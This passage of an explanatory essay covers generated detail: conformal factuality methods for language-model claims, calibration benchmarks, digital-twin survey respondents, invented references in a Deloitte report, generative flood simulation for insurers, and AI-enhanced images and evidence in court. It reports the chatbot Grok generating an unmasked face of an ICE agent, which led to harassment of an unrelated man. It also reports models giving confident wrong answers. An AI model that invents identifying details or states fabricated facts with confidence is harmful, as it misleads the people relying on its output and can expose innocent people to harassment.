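Most of the gain comes from judging each claim separately instead of the whole answer. Coarsening claims then saves about one percentage point more detail than deleting them, though that margin depends on the researchers' choice of 0.6. Coarsening may matter more for drafts worse than GPT-5.4's, since only about one in thirteen of GPT-5.4's claims lacked support.

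### Conformal factuality and its price

A user may want a guarantee on the error rate, not just a lower error rate. Conformal prediction puts a range around a predicted number so that the range contains the true value at a chosen rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, observed that a vague statement works like a wide range. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct if he was born on any farm or in any town in the state.

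Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows:

1. Collect n past answers, split each into claims, and have people label every claim as true or not.
2. Score each claim for reliability, for example by counting how often it recurs in five other answers to the same question.
3. For each past answer, find the lowest cut-off score above which all the remaining claims are true.
4. Sort these n cut-offs and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.
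5. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores below it.

With 49 past answers and an error rate of 20%, this is the 40th cut-off. At least 80% of new answers will then contain no false claim, if the new questions resemble the old ones. The theory also allows making a claim vaguer in stages, but Mohri and Hashimoto's implementation only deletes claims.

Only about a quarter of the short biographies written by GPT-4 were free of errors at first. The method raised this share to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 points. In mathematics, removing a tenth gave a similar gain. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed his date and place of birth and his award nominations but kept his newspaper career.

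The promised share of correct answers is an average over possible sets of past answers. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled only 50 answers for each kind of task and used half of them to set the cut-off. The share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so someone who asks for 80% with 25 labelled answers might well get 71%.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models answered using reference documents, conformal factuality at strict error rates often returned answers that were empty or too thin to be useful. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims, so the paper defines new measures to show the problem, such as the share of answers with at least one claim left.

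The cut-off can also fail when conditions change. When it was set with claims written by GPT-4 and applied to claims from a smaller model, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when some true claims were replaced with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. Error ranges for rainfall have the same weakness in a warming climate.

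### How reliable current models are when unsure

All of these methods need a signal that separates reliable claims from doubtful ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models have become more factual mainly because they contain more facts, and much less because they are better at recognising what they don't know. They suspect that separating truths from errors perfectly may be impossible, and propose that models express doubt instead of either answering without qualification or refusing.

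Models have improved a lot on the combined result. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores them on hard factual questions, rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones, with no penalty for refusing. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the change in questions can't explain the rise.

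If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to about 9%. So when it didn't answer correctly, it was still more likely to give a wrong answer than to hold back. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers in only 4% of such cases, the lowest rate on the test. But a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate at 8%, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

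How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy varies a lot between developers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100, averaging about 98, but was right about 82% of the time, so it made roughly ten times as many errors as its confidence implied. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Among the slightly older models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had the smallest gap.

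Badly calibrated confidence estimates can still be useful for ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra state its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry and then attempt 87 of them. Its stated chance was higher for a settled conjecture than for an unsettled one about 71% of the time. That is enough to decide which to try first, but not to take any single percentage literally.

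### Simulated survey respondents

Some companies now sell survey answers from simulated people. A language model is given a description of a person and fills in a questionnaire as if it were that person, which costs far less than a real survey. As with generated rain, whether the answers are good enough depends on their use. A government that wants the average opinion of a policy needs the right statistics, while a campaign deciding which voters to telephone needs the right answer for each person.

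In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on the characteristics of American survey respondents and rate social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the real survey, but the simulated answers varied too little, and the statistical relationships in them often differed from the real ones.

A "digital twin" is supposed to do better because the model receives a great deal of information about one real person. The largest test so far is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which used twins based on people's earlier answers to more than 500 questions on personality, thinking skills, economic choices and demographics. The researchers ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, put the same questions to 1,784 of these people and their twins, and compared each person's answers with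 their twin's.

Accuracy was 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the answer scale's length. The correlation across people, calculated for each outcome, shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
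| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% should be judged against the 63% that random answers reach. Using the full set of answers did not significantly improve accuracy over using 14 facts such as age, sex and income. It did improve the correlation, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins that both answer 3 are each off by one point, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows who scored higher.

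The twins' answers also varied too little, as generated ensembles often do, with a smaller standard deviation than the real answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their averages were wrong too, whereas a smooth rain map at least has the right total. On a typical outcome, the twins' average differed from the real one by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten real people would estimate the average about as well.

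Other tests have given better results, partly because they measured something else. An earlier study of twins built from two-hour interviews reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. A twin could do well on that measure by giving the typical answer to each question, because most people agree with certain statements and disagree with certain others. Correlation across people is a stricter test, and the right one for the campaign with its list of voters.

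Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23. Newer models may do better, but one fault is hard to fix with a larger model. The twins strongly showed the well-known effect in a classic experiment on default options but not in a new experiment on the same effect, probably because the model had learned the published result from its training data. A company that checks simulated customers against classic findings could therefore be reassured for the wrong reason, and would learn little about a product that nobody has studied.

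### Invented references in a government report

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the system for penalizing people on welfare. The department had paid 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000) for it. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that some of its sources did not exist and alerted the press. The report cited nonexistent academic papers and contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to the Associated Press account in Newsday (2025).

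After a journalist questioned the references, a deputy secretary emailed Deloitte asking for a response by the end of the same day, according to an email released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the corrected version removed more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes and had a rewritten reference list. It also disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a commercial language model service. The obvious explanation is that the model invented the faulty references, though the disclosure doesn't prove that it invented every one.

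References are prone to this kind of error because a citation needs an author, a year, a title and a journal. A model that has learned only that scholars have written about welfare penalties must either invent these details or leave the reference out. But an invented reference is much easier to expose than an invented storm, because anyone with a library catalogue can look for the paper. Deloitte or the department could have done so before publication.

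Deloitte wrote in the new version that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings, and recommendations" (Fortune, 2025). If that is true, the dozen sources it removed weren't supporting the findings, and readers of the first version had no way to know that.

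## How decision makers use and misread generated detail

Insurers depend on simulated floods, which nobody can check by looking them up, as a reader can with an invented reference. Since the 1980s insurers have used catastrophe models to estimate what hurricanes, floods and earthquakes could cost them. These models simulate thousands of possible disasters and add up the damage each would do to the insured buildings. Several of the firms that build the models now use generative AI to simulate the weather.

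### How Fathom generates 50,000 years of weather

Rare events often determine how much capital an insurer must hold, according to Gen Re's *Gen AI and Its Implications for Weather and Climate Risk Management*. But reliable weather records go back only about a century (PropertyCasualty360, *AI transforming traditional cat models*, 2026), so they may not include a flood that happens once in 200 years on average. Simulation helps because it can cover a much longer period. If a simulation is expected to contain N independent floods of a given size, chance alone makes the count uncertain by about √N, a relative error of about 1/√N.

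| Length of simulation | Expected number of 1-in-200-year floods | Typical random error in their frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.5 | 141% |
| 1,000 years | 5 | 45% |
| 50,000 years | 250 | 6% |

Marshall, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Fast emulation of climate models for precipitation and flood impact modelling*, give 50,000 years or more as an example of what insurers need. Running a conventional climate model for that long would take too much computing. The researchers work at Fathom, a flood-modelling company in Bristol that belongs to the reinsurer Swiss Re, and Fathom generates most of the years instead. Addor, Hoch and colleagues (2026), in *Generating extreme floods using multi-millennial high-resolution simulations*, describe the whole chain for the UK:

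1. The starting point is CESM2, a global climate model that scientists have run many times from slightly different starting conditions. The runs differ by chance, so together they contain weather more extreme than anything on record.
2. A diffusion model learns to imitate CESM2. It receives the weather of the preceding days and generates the next day's temperature, humidity, wind and pressure at about 100 km resolution. Its output then becomes its input, so it can carry on for many years.
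3. A second diffusion model turns this coarse weather into daily maps at about 10 km.
4. Wflow, a hydrological model based on physical processes, converts the maps into river flow.

The first diffusion model was trained on roughly 1,000 simulated years, according to The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report. Fathom then used it to generate tens of thousands of years for a projected 2030 climate. Fathom (2026) announced in January that Swiss Re is building 50,000-year flood event sets of this kind into its catastrophe model. Errors in the generated weather could therefore affect prices and capital reserves.

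### What the extra years add

The 6% in the last row covers only the random error in how often the diffusion model produces such a flood. The model learned from only 1,000 years of data, which have a 63% chance of containing at least one 1-in-1,000-year event and less than a 10% chance of containing a 1-in-10,000-year event. For rarer events, the frequencies depend on how the network extrapolates.

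A model can still learn about extreme floods that are rare in its training data, because many of them are combinations of less extreme events. Suppose a record flood requires a very wet autumn, which happens one year in ten, followed by a storm that happens one winter in 100. If the two are independent, the flood happens about once in 1,000 years, but 1,000 years of training data would contain about 100 such autumns and ten such storms. A network can learn each of them and generate the combination. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well the network has learned the relationship between wet autumns and winter storms.

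Fathom has tested the chain in several ways. Addor and colleagues report that it reproduces the frequency and severity of UK floods. In *Generalizable Generative Downscaling*, Lucas, Lord and colleagues (2026) checked the second diffusion model's rainfall distributions, power spectrum and order of wet and dry days. They then fed its maps to Wflow and compared the resulting river flows with past extremes across Europe. The river test is the most convincing, because moving the rain to the next valley would change the river flow but not a histogram or spectrum. However, it mostly covers more common floods, since past records contain few of the very rare ones for which insurers most need the model.

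Oliver Wing, Fathom's scientific director, told the *Financial Times* that "you can hallucinate some absolute slop using these techniques." According to The Decoder, models can produce events that look plausible but violate basic laws of physics. Wflow is only a partial defence because it works out where water goes after it has fallen, so it would still calculate a flood from a storm that could never form.

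The second diffusion model was also trained only on reanalysis (reconstructions of past weather), but Fathom applies it to a climate model's projections of the future. It may therefore underestimate future extremes, as most learned downscalers trained only on the past did in the CORDEX benchmark. In *Downscaling Precipitation Projections using GenAI*, Moraga, Addor and colleagues compared Fathom's model with WRF, a physics-based regional model, in the western United States, focusing on the Columbia River basin. Both models started from the same five CESM2 runs and covered 1985–2014 and 2080–2099.

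| Bias in rainfall | Fathom's model | WRF |
|---|---|---|
| Median | −12% | 1.1% |
| Standard deviation | 8.5% | 32% |

Fathom's model fairly consistently gave too little rain. WRF's errors were centred on zero but varied a lot more. A steady 12% shortfall is easier to correct (divide by 0.88) than scattered errors, so the comparison doesn't simply favour WRF. At the highest rainfall amounts, Fathom's model was too low and WRF too high, and Moraga and colleagues wrote on the slide that both are "off when it comes to extremes".

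They also checked whether the two models disagreed more in unusual weather, which would suggest that Fathom's model fails in unfamiliar conditions. The correlation was only 0.20, but they call the analysis "quick and dirty", so it's weak reassurance.

A month after the conference, Fathom's *EGU 2026* (2026) reported to a general audience that the model closely matches WRF's projections of future rainfall, "particularly for extremes". Both this claim and the slide can be true, because the claim concerns the change between the two periods. If a 200 mm storm comes out as 176 mm and both models then add 10% for future warming, they agree exactly on the change, but the future storm is 194 mm instead of 220 mm. An underwriter who read only the public summary would probably not think to ask about the starting amount.

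### Why the coarse average isn't the safe choice

Coarse data mislead insurers too. Suppose an insurer covers houses in all four cells of the rainfall example, and more than 30 mm in a cell costs it $10 million. Every real storm costs $10 million. The smooth map, with 10 mm everywhere, gives a loss of zero. A sampled map gives $10 million even when it puts the storm over the wrong cell. If the insurer covers only cell A, the samples still give the right frequency of claims, as they did for the engineer's drain. A catastrophe model doesn't need to predict where it will rain on a particular day, so the most serious objection to a sampled map, that it can put the storm in the wrong place, mostly doesn't apply.

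The losses also increasingly come from local events. Natural catastrophes cost insurers $107 billion in 2025, and 92% of that came from secondary perils, according to Swiss Re's *sigma 1/2026 natural catastrophes report* (2026). This industry category includes wildfires and severe thunderstorms, which can be much smaller than a global model's grid cells.

Simpler statistical methods don't necessarily solve the problem. *Precipitation diffusion downscaling and application to out-of-distribution simulations* (2026) compares a diffusion model over the United States with BCSD, a traditional method that corrects a climate model's bias and then spreads the result over a finer grid. BCSD underestimated precipitation on the wettest day of the year. The diffusion model was more realistic, even when its coarse input came from a second climate model, CESM2.

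The best argument for using AI to generate storms for catastrophe models is that the older method has its own limits. Insurers often use a statistical model fitted to the extremes in the historical record and to how those extremes occur together in different places. Ashcroft, Poulston and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based seasonal weather ensembles as input for fluvial flood risk*, compared it with an AI weather model run for whole winters. They combined eight starting dates in November 2023, nine slightly different versions of the weather on each date, and 14 separately trained copies of the network to simulate 1,008 winters, which took 112 hours on graphics processors.

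The AI-generated winters were judged on whether they reproduced the present climate, related rain across places and days as it really is, gave extremes credible frequencies, and included believable weather not yet recorded. In the Elbe basin, they contained a much wider variety of extreme storms than the statistical model or the historical record, and the resulting river flows were consistent with observations.

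Using 14 separately trained copies deals with one weakness of generated ensembles, since such copies often disagree about extremes. But a wider variety of storms doesn't guarantee the right odds for each. All 1,008 winters also began in the same week of the same year, so the set may underrepresent winters that start from very different conditions. Ashcroft and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept for today's climate.

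### Who buys the lower estimate

An insurer that learns its possible losses are higher than it thought may have to hold more capital. One modeller told the *Financial Times* that insurers "will generally purchase the model that allows them to do more business", meaning the one with the lower loss estimate. This single anonymous remark doesn't show how common the practice is.

An insurer that picks the model with the lowest loss estimate will tend to understate its losses, even if every model on the market is honestly built and right on average. Suppose the true loss from some flood is $100 million, and each independent model is typically off by $20 million in either direction, with errors that follow a bell curve. The lower of two estimates will average about $89 million, the lowest of three $83 million, and the lowest of five $77 million. When models are cheaper, insurers have more of them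 to choose from. A single generative model can have the same effect if someone retrains it several times and keeps the version that suits the business.

Checks inside insurance companies may not catch fabricated detail. Insurers and brokers still rely on third parties to explain catastrophe model results, according to Green (2026), in *Cat losses topped $100 billion six years running. Who checks the models?* Rosanes (2026), in *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates*, reports that exploratory research by MIT and the Society of Actuaries found that rules written for deterministic models are under strain from generative output. A deterministic model gives the same output each time for the same input, so an auditor can check a result by rerunning the model. To do this with a generative model, the auditor also needs the random numbers and the exact trained copy, and should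 probably ask for the trained copies that the company discarded.

An essay in a Society of Actuaries collection proposes using AI to explore many scenarios quickly and physics-based models to adjust the extremes. This would help with physically impossible events, but would help less in the Columbia basin, where the physics-based model overestimated extremes.

### The unmasked agent

An insurer can at least average generated detail over many storms, but people who sharpen a picture of a crime usually want to know one thing about one person, and a plausible guess is nearly useless for that.

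On 7 January 2026 a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. Users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask from frames of a bystander's video. The face it generated spread along with the name Steve Grove, but news organisations identified the agent as someone else. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes what happened to two men with roughly that name. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign. The other, Steven Grove, owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and woke to find his Facebook page under attack.

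Grove told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota (*Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, 2026). Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

Tuquero notes that Grove resembles the man in the generated images. Nobody has established where the name came from, so it's unclear whether someone matched the face to Grove or the resemblance was a coincidence that made the rumour easier to believe. Either way, the resemblance was no evidence against him, because the video didn't record the face under the mask and Grok filled it in from what it had learned about faces in general. Hany Farid, who specialises in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details, so the result can look clear but be worthless for identification.

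### Two readings of the Pretti image

On 24 January federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. Someone used AI to enhance a blurry frame from a bystander's video, and the sharper image spread worldwide. Its general shapes matched the real video, but Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) lists some of the errors. A kneeling agent had no head or visible hands, his leg had merged with a gun on the ground, and a man's boot looked like a lump of rock.

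The most consequential error was in Pretti's right hand. Video from several angles shows him holding a phone, but in the enhanced image it looked like a handgun, as Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, reports. The Department of Homeland Security had said that Pretti approached agents with a gun. A retired US general, Raymond Thomas, posted the image in response to government statements about the shooting. (Pretti did have a gun. Authenticated footage shows an agent taking it from a holster on his belt.)

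Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, used the same picture for the opposite purpose. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that he displayed it on the Senate floor while condemning the killing, then posted a video of the speech on 29 January. His office admitted the mistake the next day. Staff had taken a widely circulated image and "didn't realize until after the fact" that it had been edited.

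One side used an invented object to support its account and the other used the sharpness of the whole scene, despite the missing head. In the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026), Farid said this image was harder to deal with than most because it mixed real elements with hallucinated ones. Anyone who called it fake could seem to be denying that the shooting happened.

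Subtler changes got past professional editors. The cable channel MS NOW aired a portrait of Pretti in which an AI model had broadened his shoulders, tanned his skin and made his nose less pronounced, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). The channel said it had found the picture online and didn't know it had been edited.

These cases can't establish that people believed the pictures because they were sharp. People were angry, the events were real, and people scrutinize an image less when it fits what they already think. To isolate the effect of sharpness, an experimenter would have to randomly show people the blurry frame, a correctly sharpened version or a wrongly sharpened one, then ask what was in the hand and how sure they were. If the wrong version raised confidence as much as the right one, sharpness would be raising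 trust regardless of accuracy. The same design would work for rain maps at 100 km and 10 km, or for "$4.73 billion" against "a few billion".

### Washington v. Puloka

Joshua Puloka killed three people during a fight at a bar in Washington state and argued that he fired in self-defence and did not mean to kill any of them (Quimbee, *State v. Puloka*). A bystander had recorded about ten seconds of low-resolution video with motion blur on an iPhone. The defence hired a videographer to sharpen the clip with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and Adobe Premiere Pro. The videographer had no forensic training, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*.

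According to Mondaq's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the prosecution's expert objected that the enhanced video had 16 times as many pixels as the original, and that the software had added information, removed visual flaws and altered shapes and colours. Turning each recorded pixel into 16 is the same operation as splitting a coarse rain cell into a four-by-four grid.

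On 29 March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the AI-enhanced video. Under Washington's Frye standard, the defence had to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepted the technique. Film-makers use Topaz widely, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the judge took the relevant community to be forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. He criticised "opaque methods" that represent what the AI model "thinks" should be shown, Gizmodo reported. He also feared a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about a process that nobody could review, according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

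The case also involved an alternative, nearest-neighbour enlargement, which repeats each recorded pixel as a larger block. CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, an unofficial brief, includes the argument that this method is less likely to mislead people about how much detail the camera captured. The enlarged image is ugly, but it lets a juror see at once that, for example, the camera recorded a hand as only six grey squares.

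The decision depended on whether forensic analysts accepted the method, so it would not necessarily exclude an enhancement tool with published error rates and a procedure that others could repeat. Other courts also don't have to follow it, because it came from a trial court. Leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the ruling but expect courts to eventually accept similar technology (Newman, 2024, *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*).

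### The stalled federal rule

US federal courts use a different test, Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. Because the rule covers witnesses, a party might try to avoid it by presenting a program's conclusions to a jury without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to machine-generated evidence offered that way, with an exception for basic scientific instruments (the text is in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*). It would not have applied in Puloka even in federal court, because the defence called an expert.

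Rule 707 is not in force. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee that drafted the rule decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and in June the committee above it returned it for revision and further study alongside the separate problem of deepfakes. A small conference on the draft was due in autumn 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

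The American Bar Association calls the proposed federal evidence rule for AI redundant because existing rules already cover complex computer analysis. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that the rule would make it easier to present a program's conclusions without an expert to explain them. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that the current rules already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

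The new rule's effect depends largely on what judges do now. It could let in more machine conclusions if judges normally refuse those offered without an expert, but it would keep some out if judges now admit them without testing their reliability. A count of recent rulings would help more than another round of comments.

### Several samples side by side

Most people will never have a judge to screen what they see, so how software presents its output matters. The software could show several samples together. This happened by accident on social media with the masked agent, where other versions of the image had him smiling or holding a phone with both hands. Anyone who saw three versions side by side could tell that Grok wasn't recovering something the camera had recorded.

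Two samples often aren't enough, since in the four-cell example they agree a quarter of the time. Catching unlikely alternatives takes far more samples. If there's a 5% chance that the object in a hand is a phone, ten samples will all miss the phone 60% of the time, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of including it. Nobody will compare 59 pictures, so a developer could group them and show one from each group with its share of the total. Someone also has to prevent users from keeping the sample they like best, which is a smaller version of the insurers' problem.

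### Probabilities over an area

For rain, a probability over a suitable area is usually better than a set of maps, because a planner can act on it directly. If precautions cost C and prevent a loss of L, they are worthwhile when the chance of flooding is above C/L. The threshold is 10% in one evacuation example and 33% in the other, and the 25% chance in each cell falls between them.

The area has to be large enough for the probability to be calibrated, and UKCP09's critics argued that 25 km was too small. An insurer with houses in both cells A and B still needs complete maps, as does the engineer whose river drains both.

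Probabilities are not useful for reconstructing a masked face. Software could in principle report that thousands of lower faces fit the same eyes, but a user who asked to see a masked man's whole face would learn only that the request was a bad idea.

### Marking what the camera recorded

The third option is to visibly separate measured content from generated content. The edited Pretti image carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add. Briceño found it by uploading the picture to Gemini, but only after the image had spread. The watermark was good evidence that Google's tool had created or edited the image. However, this kind of watermark doesn't show viewers whether the phone or the pavement was invented.

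Visible labels have the same timing problem. The White House posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong, altered to make her appear to be crying during her arrest. The Minnesota Star Tribune reports that the post now carries a disclaimer on X. The photograph was a deliberate falsification, not a failed enhancement, but labels on posts fail in the same way for both because people copy the picture without the post. Durbin's staff, for example, got their picture from general circulation.

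Marking individual pixels in a sharpened image as recorded or invented is hard because almost all of them are partly both. Each coarse value fixes the average of 16 new pixels, and the software sets their individual values. NPR instead printed the original frame next to the generated one, within the same picture, so readers could see what the camera recorded and what the software added. A catastrophe model's report could similarly print the loss estimate from the 1,000 simulated years next to the one from 50,000 generated years. If the two differ by more than the random error of the shorter run, the generated years have changed the answer and someone should find out why.

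### Refusing to enhance

Software should refuse some requests, such as those to unmask a particular person. Only one face is correct, the input doesn't contain it, and a wrong one can lead a mob to a stranger's home. More samples or a better model won't help. Grok should have declined, and developers could train chatbots to recognise such requests.

Refusing to use generated detail has drawbacks in other cases. A flood planner without a fine map still has to build a drain, and will use the coarse average or a guess. An insurer that won't use generated storms still has a century of records and a statistical model fitted to them. The Pretti frame falls between these cases. Without a sharpened version, people would have argued about a blurry frame. But they didn't need a sharper one, because other bystanders had filmed the same moment from other angles, and their videos showed him holding a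 phone.
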